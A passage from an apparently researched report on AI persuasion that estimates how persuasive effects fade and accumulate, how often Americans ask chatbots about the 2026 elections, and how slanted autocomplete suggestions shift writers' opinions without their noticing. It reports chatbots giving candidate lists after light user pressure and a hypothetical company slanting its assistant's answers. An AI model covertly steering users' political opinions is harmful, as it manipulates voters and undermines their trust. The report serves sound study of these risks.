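But fading doesn't seem to be steady. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their comparison of AI with human experts, and 2,782 rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it was left. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

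The 14% is uncertain, because the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance. Still, it suggests that most of an effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The effects of newspaper opinion pieces seem to fade in a similar way. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which these effects halved over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. Other studies in the review, on subjects such as campaign advertising and climate change, found fairly rapid fading and little lasting effect.

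The long-run influence of a regular source depends mostly on the share of each push that never fades, which is the quantity experiments measure worst. Suppose that share is 14%. A weekly push of 0.1 points would then add 0.014 lasting points each week, or about 0.7 after a year, while the part that fades would settle at under 0.4. After five years, the lasting part would be about 3.6 points, or 0.8 if the true share is 3%, near the bottom of the plausible range.

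Some effects may hardly fade. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss their reasons with an AI. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was undiminished two months later. One possible explanation is that the AI answered the particular evidence each person had given, and few people later hear a rebuttal. By contrast, people hear new arguments about taxes or candidates every week.

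Effects on behaviour may fade faster than effects on attitudes. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Whether a second message adds to the first

Baum and colleagues ran three experiments to measure how effects fade and accumulate. Americans read or watched a short item from Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC or a non-political source, and answered policy questions in more than one week.

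In two of the experiments, both run in 2021, participants chose which of nine large companies the government should break up. Right after watching a video clip from MSNBC, people chose on average 0.49 more companies than those who had watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47% of the original. A Fox News clip reduced the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, when the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the experiment with written articles, the MSNBC effect was at least as large after a week as at first, while the Fox News effect had vanished.

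Baum and colleagues conclude that even a short article or clip can have an effect that lasts a week. Their results support this for some of the messages, but vary too much between messages to give a reliable weekly figure for the model.

Only the earlier experiment, in November 2017, could test whether effects accumulate. It began with 7,393 people and concerned the legalisation of marijuana. Some participants read a political article from the same channel in each of the first two weeks. Others read an article about grocery shopping in the first week and a political article in the second. If effects accumulate, the people who read two political articles should have changed their opinions more.

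The results did not reliably show that a second article added to the effect of the first, but they were far too imprecise to rule it out. The researchers assigned reading in both weeks to only 1,194 people, whom they split among nine combinations of articles. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anything from 5.9 times that of one article to 4.6 times as large in the opposite direction.

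The researchers then calculated that a proper test with all nine combinations would need 33,083 people, even if the second article added as much as the first, which they consider unlikely. A version restricted to Fox News, with three groups, would need 11,028. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the added effect, so the three-group version would need about 44,000 people if the second article added only half as much as the first.

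They conclude that researchers can hardly learn from experiments of this kind whether the effects of partisan media accumulate. In studies of real audiences, an effect may grow over time, but it is hard to tell whether accumulation is the cause. The estimated effect of Fox News on the Republican vote grew from 0.46 points in 2000 to 6.34 in 2008, but people choose how much to watch, and those who keep watching may have been moving to the right anyway.

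### The case for large lifetime effects

Some researchers think that short experiments miss most of the influence of media. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that careful studies tend to find that media and peers hardly change people's attitudes, yet attitudes to religion, race, sex and family size vary enormously between countries and generations. Genes change too slowly to explain this variation. Economic circumstances don't seem to explain it either, because migrants usually keep their attitudes for decades after their circumstances change. Cunningham concludes that other people and the media must shape attitudes through a vast number of contacts that each have a small effect.

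He lists conditions under which small measured effects could be consistent with large total ones. Effects might last a very long time, so that childhood experience still influences an adult. Influence might come through many weak social ties, while studies look at a single strong one, such as a roommate. People might absorb political attitudes from material that isn't openly political. Attitudes might depend on the average of everything a person has heard rather than the total amount.

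Averaging explains how messages can shape an opinion together even though each has almost no effect alone. Suppose a person's opinion on a 0-to-100 scale is the average position of the 10,000 messages they have heard on a subject. Those messages together determine the opinion completely, but one more could move it by at most a hundredth of a point, too little for an experiment to detect.

The same assumption implies that a new persuader changes opinions slowly. If a person's opinion stands at 50 and a campaign sends them 100 messages that all argue for a position of 100, their opinion rises by only about half a point. To raise it by 10 points, the campaign would have to send 2,500 messages. To have influence, a source must therefore make up a large share of what a person hears for a long time.

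Cunningham uses the example of migrants to show that economic circumstances don't determine attitudes, but migrants also encounter different newspapers, television and neighbours in their new country. If they still keep their attitudes for decades, years of new exposure in adulthood have changed them very little. That fits a theory in which early experience matters most, and leaves less room for persuaders who first reach people as adults.

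The political scientist Kevin Munger reached a similar position shortly after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He objected that experiments on media effects vary the message and the audience but keep exposure at about 15 minutes. In the 1940s, Carl Hovland could show soldiers an entire propaganda film, just as they would normally have watched it. Today's audiences watch for hours every day, so a 15-minute session is only a small fraction of what they see.

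Munger also observes that effects rarely differ by more than a factor of two between types of people or types of message. He argues that if a unit of media moves everybody slightly and by a similar amount, researchers should mainly measure how people spend their time. This applies the claim about exposure to duration, but it depends on the effects of each unit adding up. If the second hour adds much less than the first, counting hours will exaggerate the influence of heavy use.

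### Experiments that changed people's media for weeks

A more direct test is to change what people see for weeks or months and then measure their opinions. Researchers have done this several times with American audiences:

| Audience | Change | Length | Effect on political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News viewers, 2020 | Watched CNN for nearly six hours a week | 30 days | Several attitudes became more moderate |
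| Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 | Newest posts first instead of the algorithm's choice | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook users, 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook users, 2018 | Left the platform | 4 weeks | Less polarised |
| Facebook users, 2020 | Left the platform | 6 weeks | Possibly less support for Trump |
| X users, 2023 | Switched the algorithm on | 7 weeks | More conservative on policies and current events |
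| X users, 2023 | Switched the algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |

The first experiment changed people's viewing the most. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited about 800 people who regularly watched Fox News and rarely watched CNN. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), participants reported an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to check they were paying attention.

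After a month, these viewers had learned things that Fox News had covered little, and *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* describes their attitudes as more moderate. For example, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by post. That is a large change for committed partisans little more than a month before a presidential election. But it took roughly 25 hours of television, about 170 times as long as the average AI conversation in the 707-issue experiments. The comparison is loose because CNN covered many subjects in that time. Still, if effects added up by the minute, 25 hours should have changed these viewers' politics far more than it did.

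When the payments stopped, most participants returned to their old habits and the effects mostly faded. Broockman told PolitiFact that people who watch partisan media "don't want to watch alternatives". A persuader can buy a month of attention from a hostile audience, but here it cost nearly $400 per person.

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram were much larger, with more than 20,000 users on each platform in the feed comparison. Putting the newest posts first changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it did not detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes. Showing people less content from like-minded sources had no detectable effect either.

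These results are hard to reconcile with a large effect that builds up and fades at the rates measured for AI conversations. If people retain about 80% of an effect each week, three months is long enough for a new effect to reach about 95% of its long-run level, or for an existing one to lose about 95% of its strength after the source is removed. So either the feeds had little influence on these attitudes, their influence fades far more slowly, or something sustained it after the change.

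The experiment on X supports the last of these. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

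Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

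Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so after the switch to the algorithm, users' chronological feeds would have included 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Users still follow these accounts when the algorithm is switched off, so people who had used it for years went on seeing much of the same content.

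An effect can therefore last because people remember an argument or because the first contact leads to more. In the second case, the persuader has gained a regular audience, and the retained share in the model depends on what people see next as well as what they remember.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default, perhaps in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and might have reacted differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues also measured opinions only once after the seven weeks began, so they can't tell whether the effect grew steadily or appeared in the first few days.

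Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen suggests that such deeper loyalties may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The result would also be the same if the feed never changed them.

Leaving a platform altogether also removes the accounts a person follows, and studies of this have found slightly more evidence of an effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In 2020, leaving it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

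Some effects of changing a feed last only while the change is in place. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. People who saw fewer of them reported about 5 points less anger while using the feed, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. Neither difference was significant after the experiment ended.

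### What can stop effects from adding up

The basic model has no upper limit, which makes it unreliable for powerful messages. If a weekly AI conversation raised agreement by 9 points and people retained 80% of the effect from week to week, the modeled effect would level off at 45 points. A group that started at 50% agreement would end up at 95%. This is unrealistic because the people who are easiest to persuade move first, leaving a more resistant audience for later conversations.

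Even a small campaign can run out of people to persuade. Suppose only 1 person in 100 is open to an argument, and each week's message persuades a tenth of those who are open to it but not yet persuaded. The first message gains 0.1 points, as before. Once half of the open group agrees, the next message gains only 0.05 points. If 90% of the effect lasts from one week to the next, the campaign also loses 0.05 points a week, so the effect stops growing at 0.5 points instead of the 1 point it would reach if every message gained 0.1.

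Experiments with repeated messages suggest that this kind of saturation is common. Baum and colleagues cite Matthew Levendusky's finding that a second like-minded editorial polarised people further, but by less than the first. Another study they cite found no additional effect from repetition. Participants may also have heard the argument before the experiment, in which case even the first message is a repetition.

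Opposing messages reduce the long-run effect in proportion to their strength. If a rival pushes opinion back by 0.08 points a week, the net weekly push falls from 0.1 points to 0.02. If 90% of the effect carries over each week, the long-run effect then falls from 1 point to 0.2. Repetition helps a persuader only to the extent that they out-persuade their opponents. It helps most when opponents can't reach the same people or don't know the persuasion is happening.

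Repetition can also tire or annoy people. The repeated climate messages described earlier put off people who distrusted scientific authority, and fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* reports that these people found the messages harder to understand and more exhausting to read with repetition. They may also have felt reactance, the urge to resist a message because someone seems to be pushing it. People who trusted scientists found the repeated messages easier to read and became more supportive.

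Repeated contact can divide a mixed audience more than it persuades it. If a message moves two-thirds of the audience 0.1 points towards it each week and one-third 0.1 points away, it adds an average of only 0.033 points a week. If 90% of the effect carries over from each week to the next, the long-run average settles a third of a point towards the message, while the two groups end up 2 points further apart.

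### Repeated conversations with an AI

Researchers have measured the effects of one AI conversation months later, but they have not established what further conversations on the same subject would add. In the comparison with human experts, many people took part several times, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

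The closest data so far come from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 adults in Italy talked to an AI once a week for four weeks in the spring of 2025. Each person kept the same model and the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) throughout. After each ten-turn conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion.

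These data can show whether people feel less persuaded by the fourth conversation than by the first, but not how much the AI changed anyone's mind. There was no control group, and people can misjudge how far their opinions have moved. The AI was instructed to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and keep to the subject, whereas the British chatbots tried to persuade people of a fixed position.

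The effects of different kinds of conversation may fade at different rates. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side with an AI became more sympathetic to opponents immediately, while people who had to argue against their own side seemed to gain more understanding later and keep it for longer. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory. Baum and colleagues note that recent research has mostly failed to find such delayed effects, except in limited circumstances.

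Researchers could test the basic model's prediction. If each monthly conversation raised agreement by 9 points and 40% of the effect lasted until the next, the total gain would level off at 15 points just after each conversation and 6 points just before the following one. That would be a large effect for nine minutes of attention a month, but it would not keep growing.

The true figure could be lower because the AI's effect seems to depend on how many claims it makes. An AI that presents 37 claims in the first conversation has probably used its best ones and would have to repeat itself in the second. The figure could also be higher if the AI remembers the person's objections and returns with better answers. There isn't strong evidence for either possibility.

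Testing this would be much easier for AI conversations than for news articles because a single conversation has a larger effect. If a conversation has three times the effect of the Fox News article, the three-group design would need about 1,200 people instead of 11,028, assuming the second conversation adds as much as the first. If it adds half as much, the experiment would need about 4,900 people, fewer than took part in the comparison with human experts. Getting participants to come back would be harder. Of the 2,644 people who registered for the Italian study, 814 completed all four conversations.

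## How often people bring political questions to assistants

Assistants already have an audience, which persuaders usually have to find first. People open assistants for their own reasons, often every day, and read the answers because they asked for them. A company that wanted to persuade its assistant's users would not have to pay to recruit them.

A popular assistant could remove the limit on reach and attention for whoever controls it. The extent depends on how often users raise subjects that someone might want to persuade them about, and so far they seldom ask about elections. About half of American adults used chatbots in 2026, but in October only 8% said they were using them for information about the midterms.

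### The argument from interaction time

The 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argued before ChatGPT existed that assistants could persuade people. It accepts that brief contact rarely changes minds. Canvassing and propaganda have had small measured effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched party leanings between 2011 and 2017. People may also have evolved to resist manipulation by strangers.

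However, the essay suggests that friends and partners influence people's views much more, although it admits that good data are hard to get. They spend many hours with one person, which no campaign could afford to do for millions of voters, but an AI could. The essay argues that AI could have a very large effect on opinion without being more persuasive than a human, if people spend a lot of time with it.

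The essay describes two ways this might happen. In one, people use an AI companion for months, half of them form an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In the other, an assistant gives good answers on everyday matters that people can check. They come to trust it on questions they can't check, let it summarise the news, and find it hard to switch to another product. The essay gives each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, and calls these numbers "very made-up".

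The argument also accounts for persuasive effects that fade. An AI that people trust more than other sources can keep influencing them without changing their minds permanently, as long as they come back before the effect wears off. People who open an assistant every day do that without encouragement.

People who trust an assistant about recipes may not trust it about politics. According to Lebanon24, a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organisation, found that only about 22% of people had much confidence in AI to give neutral information about candidates. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports a political consultants' survey in which 1% trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, compared with 27% who trusted national news organisations. But sources that people say they distrust can still influence them.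 Participants in the 2024 election experiments knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, and their opinions still shifted.

Another problem with the comparison to a partner is that an assistant mostly waits for a question, while a partner who cares about politics will bring it up at dinner. Someone could use an assistant for an hour a day and never prompt it to discuss a candidate, so total time with it may be a poor measure of political exposure.

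### How many people use assistants, and for what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% used them daily. ChatGPT alone reached 44% of adults, a larger share than the 35% of households that could receive Fox News in 2000.

The half of the country that doesn't use chatbots may be slow to start. In Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. If everyone who said they were at least somewhat likely to start did so, and nobody stopped, about 60% of adults would use chatbots. Among people under 30, 66% use them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over.

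Most people use chatbots for something other than politics. In the February survey, 42% of adults said they used them to search for information, 13% to get news, and only 4% for companionship. For now, then, the assistant described in the essay is a more realistic way to reach a mass audience than the companion.

These figures count anyone who has a habit, however occasional. Records of conversations show how much of the use is political. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September, about six weeks before the election. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) gives the results:

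| Subject of the conversation | Share | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 14,400 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | About 1,300 |
| Asking how to vote | 0.01% | About 25 |

At these rates, a person who has one conversation a day would have about 21 a year that touch on politics in the broad sense, and fewer than two about elections. A minority of users probably account for many of the political ones, as with most political content online. Anthropic expected the share to rise as the election approached. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that people look for more political information near elections and want information from Claude rather than recommendations.

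Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product has little influence on elections. Still, elections would be a common subject only if the figures were wrong by a very large factor.

Even if only a small share of chatbot conversations are about elections, they can far outnumber the conversations campaigns have with voters. Suppose that the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily have one conversation a day, and that these are about elections as often as conversations with Claude are. In a country of about 270 million adults, they would have about 330,000 conversations about elections every day. Vector Political, the firm that runs AI texting for Democrats, reported about a tenth as many over its whole midterm campaign.

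### What the midterm surveys found

The best evidence on how many people bring political questions to assistants, as opposed to how many conversations are political, is Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Between 12 and 18 October, Pew asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections, and 8% said yes. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people.

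*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that these adults make up 15% of chatbot users. Of the 427 Pew surveyed, about three-quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. Suggestions for how to make their choices were sought by 40%, or about 3% of all adults. Because the group is small, its percentages could be off by almost 6 points either way.

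In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*, 1% of respondents named chatbots as their main source for the results, and even among people under 30 only 2% did. By comparison, 29% named television, 20% news websites and apps, 16% social media and 14% search engines.

That question undercounts chatbot use, because someone who asked ChatGPT about one race but mainly watched television would count as a television viewer. Results are also easy to find without a chatbot. But 60% of adults said they had gone looking for the results, which is when a chatbot should be most useful, and hardly any of them relied mainly on one.

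People probably come across political news by chance less often with assistants than on social media. In late 2025, 73% of people under 30 told Pew that they generally come across news instead of seeking it out. Of the age groups Pew reported, this one is also the most likely to use chatbots. A young person who never looks for political news may see some while scrolling through videos, but is less likely to see it while asking an assistant to fix a spreadsheet. Assistants could therefore have their largest audience among people who give them few occasions to discuss politics.

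Several other surveys give much higher figures than Pew's 8%. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) asked 1,892 registered voters in May about their plans. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in April whether they use chatbots to learn about politics. The National Conference on Citizenship, working with Carter Center researchers, asked twice, two weeks apart, about particular election tasks.

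| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, November | Chatbots were their main source for the results | 1% of adults |
| Pew Research Center, October | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| CaucusAI, May | Planning to get political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
| National Conference on Citizenship, second wave | Used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor | 25% |
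| National Conference on Citizenship, second wave | Used AI for at least one election task | 40% |
| Verasight, April | Use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, however rarely | Up to 44% of adults |

Wording probably explains much of the spread in these figures. Verasight found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so the remaining 44% could include people who have only once asked something like what a tariff is. Pew's question covers only information related to one year's elections. Asking about several tasks also tends to produce a higher total than asking one general question, because each task gives people another chance to remember something they did.

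Timing may explain some of the rest. The share using AI for at least one election task rose from 28% to 40% in two weeks, and the share looking up candidates rose from 14% to 25%. Many people leave this kind of research until shortly before they vote, so Pew's mid-October figure could also have risen by election day.

But wording and timing probably don't explain the whole difference. If 40% of adults had used AI for an election task while 49% used chatbots at all, about four in five chatbot users would have done so. Pew's figure was 15%. The survey with the higher figure may have reached too many heavy users of AI, or its respondents may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and interviews some people by telephone, which makes it less likely to overrepresent heavy users. However, only 3% of the people it originally sampled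 answered, so it depends on weighting to correct for those who didn't.

The most credible figure for deliberate chatbot use in mid-October is therefore 8%. It probably misses many people who read AI-written answers without thinking of them as coming from a chatbot. CaucusAI expects far more voters to see AI election information in Google's search summaries than to ask a chatbot for it. Search engines had 14% in Pew's November survey, and some of those people presumably read an AI summary of their search results.

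Press reports also cite a figure of 36% from each of two different studies, but neither figure is a share of all voters. In the National Conference on Citizenship survey, 36% of the people who described how they used AI for elections had asked about candidates, their positions or their records. In an experiment at Yale University, 36% of participants asked a chatbot to help them choose whom to vote for.

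### What people ask once they are talking about an election

Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* describes the Yale experiment. In October, the researchers had about 2,500 people in the 35 states with Senate races use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to look for election information. All already used chatbots at least weekly and could ask whatever they liked. Most wanted basic information, such as who was running.

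The 36% who asked for help choosing is close to Pew's finding that 40% of people who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions. It is much higher than Anthropic's figure, in which about 1 in 50 election conversations included a request for a recommendation. Part of the reason is that Pew and Yale count people and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who asks for advice in one of ten election conversations counts as a person who sought advice, but nine of the ten conversations contain no request. Asking for suggestions is also broader than asking how to vote. And the Yale study was about elections, which may have led some participants to ask questions they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

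Some voters go into much more depth than these averages suggest. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. He explained that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, then worked through the races one by one.

Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots mainly for minor local races, because local newspapers had closed or stopped covering those races. Voters know little about the candidates in these races, and information tends to sway people most when they know little. The total number of election conversations may therefore understate how much influence an assistant could have in a particular county.

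### What ChatGPT and its competitors answer

An assistant can only push opinion in one direction if its answers lean that way. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, tested for such a lean in people's own ChatGPT accounts, where the system could draw on its stored memory of the user. It recruited people in five states with close Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine), 160 before the election and 167 about a week after it. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden from them.

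With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second figure was not quite statistically significant. This lean would tend to reinforce what people already think. Much of it would cancel out across the country, because answers to Democrats and Republicans would shift in opposite directions.

Some answers leaned the same way for everybody. On a set of news questions, the average rating was about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side in both rounds, a noticeable slant on a scale that only goes to 3. The rating depends on what the two AI judges consider neutral, though, and even accurate criticism of a Republican administration could count as favouring Democrats. The audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and its results are preliminary.

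Before the election, when participants named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT picked a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. A week after the election, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it picked a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. It did so equally often with memory on and off.

The sources also changed. Before the election, 78% of answers to these questions cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, but none did afterwards. OpenAI had announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that the nonprofit's information was live in ChatGPT. Princeton CITP could not tell whether the assistant had started picking a candidate because the sources changed, the election ended or the question was in the past tense.

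The Yale results seem to contradict the audit. When users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. When users asked for a choice without sharing their views, only Grok recommended anyone with any regularity, in 14% of conversations.

The most likely explanation is that the Princeton extension sent a single message with one priority, while the Yale participants could go back and forth. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own tests. Five chatbots all declined to recommend candidates at first. After NPR said the user was in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four of them produced one, while Gemini still declined. Single-question tests therefore underestimate how much advice a persistent user can get.

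A recommendation based on the user's views isn't necessarily persuasion. If a voter says that abortion rights matter most and the assistant correctly names the candidate who supports them, it has saved the voter some reading. The assistant has more influence when it chooses which issues to ask about. A voter who agrees with one candidate on abortion and the other on taxes could get either recommendation, depending on which issue the assistant raised first. The Yale researchers point out that the chatbot's questions shape what users reveal and so what it recommends. They did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, or whether people followed them.

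Even an assistant that favours neither side may affect how people vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with a voter-information chatbot, involving 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used the chatbot reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. If such a chatbot raised turnout mostly among young people, who use assistants most, it could help one party even if its answers were unbiased.

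Mistakes in chatbots' answers can also lead to lost votes. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots in October and found that 5.9% of their answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a registration deadline. Claude had one of the worst records. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface, but the researchers say a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results. Errors like these probably hurt voters of both parties, so their net effect on an election should be much smaller than the number of people they affect.

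Campaigns can influence an assistant's answers without owning it. NPR reports that some now write web pages so that chatbots will pick them up and repeat them. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, which works on election law, warns that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". This should be easiest in local races where assistants have little else to cite. In a major race, opponents can do the same, so the campaigns compete for a place among the assistant's sources.

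### An upper bound on the votes at stake

These figures allow a rough estimate of the most that election questions could have done in 2026 if every chatbot had slanted every answer towards the same party:

largest shift = share of adults who ask × effect per person × share of the effect that survives

The share of people who ask is Pew's 8%. The effect per person comes from The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*, which quotes David Rand as saying that about 1 in 25 participants changed their voting intention in the American experiment, and about 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland. If all of these changes are counted as gains for one side, the effect is 4 percentage points in the American experiment and 10 in the other two countries. The share of the effect that remains outside an experiment is the least certain figure, so the table uses a wide range, including the 14%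 and 1% that Chen and colleagues considered for advertisements.

| Share of the effect that survives | Shift among all adults, if the effect is 4 points | If the effect is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 points | 0.80 points |
| 50% | 0.16 points | 0.40 points |
| 14% | 0.045 points | 0.11 points |
| 1% | 0.003 points | 0.008 points |

Among about 270 million adults, the top row implies that roughly 860,000 to 2.2 million people would change their voting intention. If they all voted and moved directly from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by twice that number. The shift is about the size of the Fox News effect in towns that had the channel in 2000. It would be too small to transform a country's politics but large enough to decide a close election.

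This is an upper bound because several of its assumptions are too generous. Many of the 8% only wanted to find their polling place or check a rumour, and heard far less determined argument than participants in the experiments did. If only the 3.2% of adults who wanted suggestions for their choices are open to influence, the top row falls to between 0.13 and 0.32 points. Users might also notice a slant that strong, or read about it in the news, and switch to a competitor. The companies' answers also did not all favour one party nearly this strongly.

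The figure in the bottom row is probably too low, however, because people who ask a question usually read the answer. The effect would still fade before election day for people who asked early, and other sources would contradict the answer. No experiment has measured how much of a persuasive effect remains when people choose to talk to their own assistant.

The bound is higher if Pew's figure is too low. If we replace that figure with the 25% of people who looked up candidates in the National Conference on Citizenship survey, the top row becomes 1 to 2.5 points. The bound could also be higher in a local race that few people know anything about. One company could come close to the bound by itself, because about nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT.

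An assistant has a much larger audience than a campaign that has to recruit strangers. Only 0.9% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid offer had a real conversation, while 8% of adults had asked chatbots about the election by mid-October without anyone paying them. At $3.63 in advertising per unpaid recruit, 21.6 million conversations would have cost a campaign about $78 million, if it could have found that many people willing to talk. Assistants therefore loosen the exposure constraint considerably, but 92% of adults had not asked one about the election by then.

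The bound covers only votes that change because people ask about elections. Conversations about politics, policy or social issues are about eleven times as common on Claude as conversations about elections. Policy opinions are also easier to shift than votes, so a slanted assistant could change what people think about taxes or immigration more than how they vote.

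## How assistants can influence people who asked for something else

Most people who open an assistant want help with an email, a search or a purchase. If assistants can shift opinions during those tasks, their audience is everyone who uses them. In the United States that is about half of adults, or roughly 130 million people, compared with the 8% who had asked a chatbot about the midterms by mid-October. These users could encounter an argument without seeking one out, as many television viewers once encountered the news.

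An assistant could convey an opinion through the words it suggests, the summary it places above search results, the products it recommends or the messages it sends unprompted. Researchers have studied some of these much more closely than others.

### Writing suggestions

Many email programs and word processors offer to finish people's sentences. The suggestions appear where the writer is already looking, so they don't have to compete for attention as an advertisement would. To test whether slanted suggestions affect what people think, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. People with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who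 wrote alone (Waldron 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and were more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion it argued for.

The assistant might simply have supplied arguments that people hadn't thought of. Some of the same researchers tested this explanation in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. A control group wrote without help.

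The suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the control group, and had more effect than the list. A five-point scale has four steps, so this is about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. AI conversations in the British experiments on 707 issues, where the AI openly argued for a position, moved opinion by a similar 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because the half-point figure comes from a single topic.

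About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. They presumably read the suggestions before rejecting them. Because they chose whether to accept, they may have differed from the others, but people who reject every suggestion are unlikely to be the ones most inclined to agree.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, the opinions of people who saw the assistant's suggestions moved towards its position, while those of the control group did not. Warning people about the slant before they wrote, or telling them about it straight afterwards, made no detectable difference. Most people who saw the suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant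 had influenced them.

Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest why people don't resist more. Writers felt they stayed in control even when they accepted opinionated suggestions. One writer who disagreed with the assistant's position still accepted a few suggestions, partly to see how the feature worked, and thought about how to delete them later.

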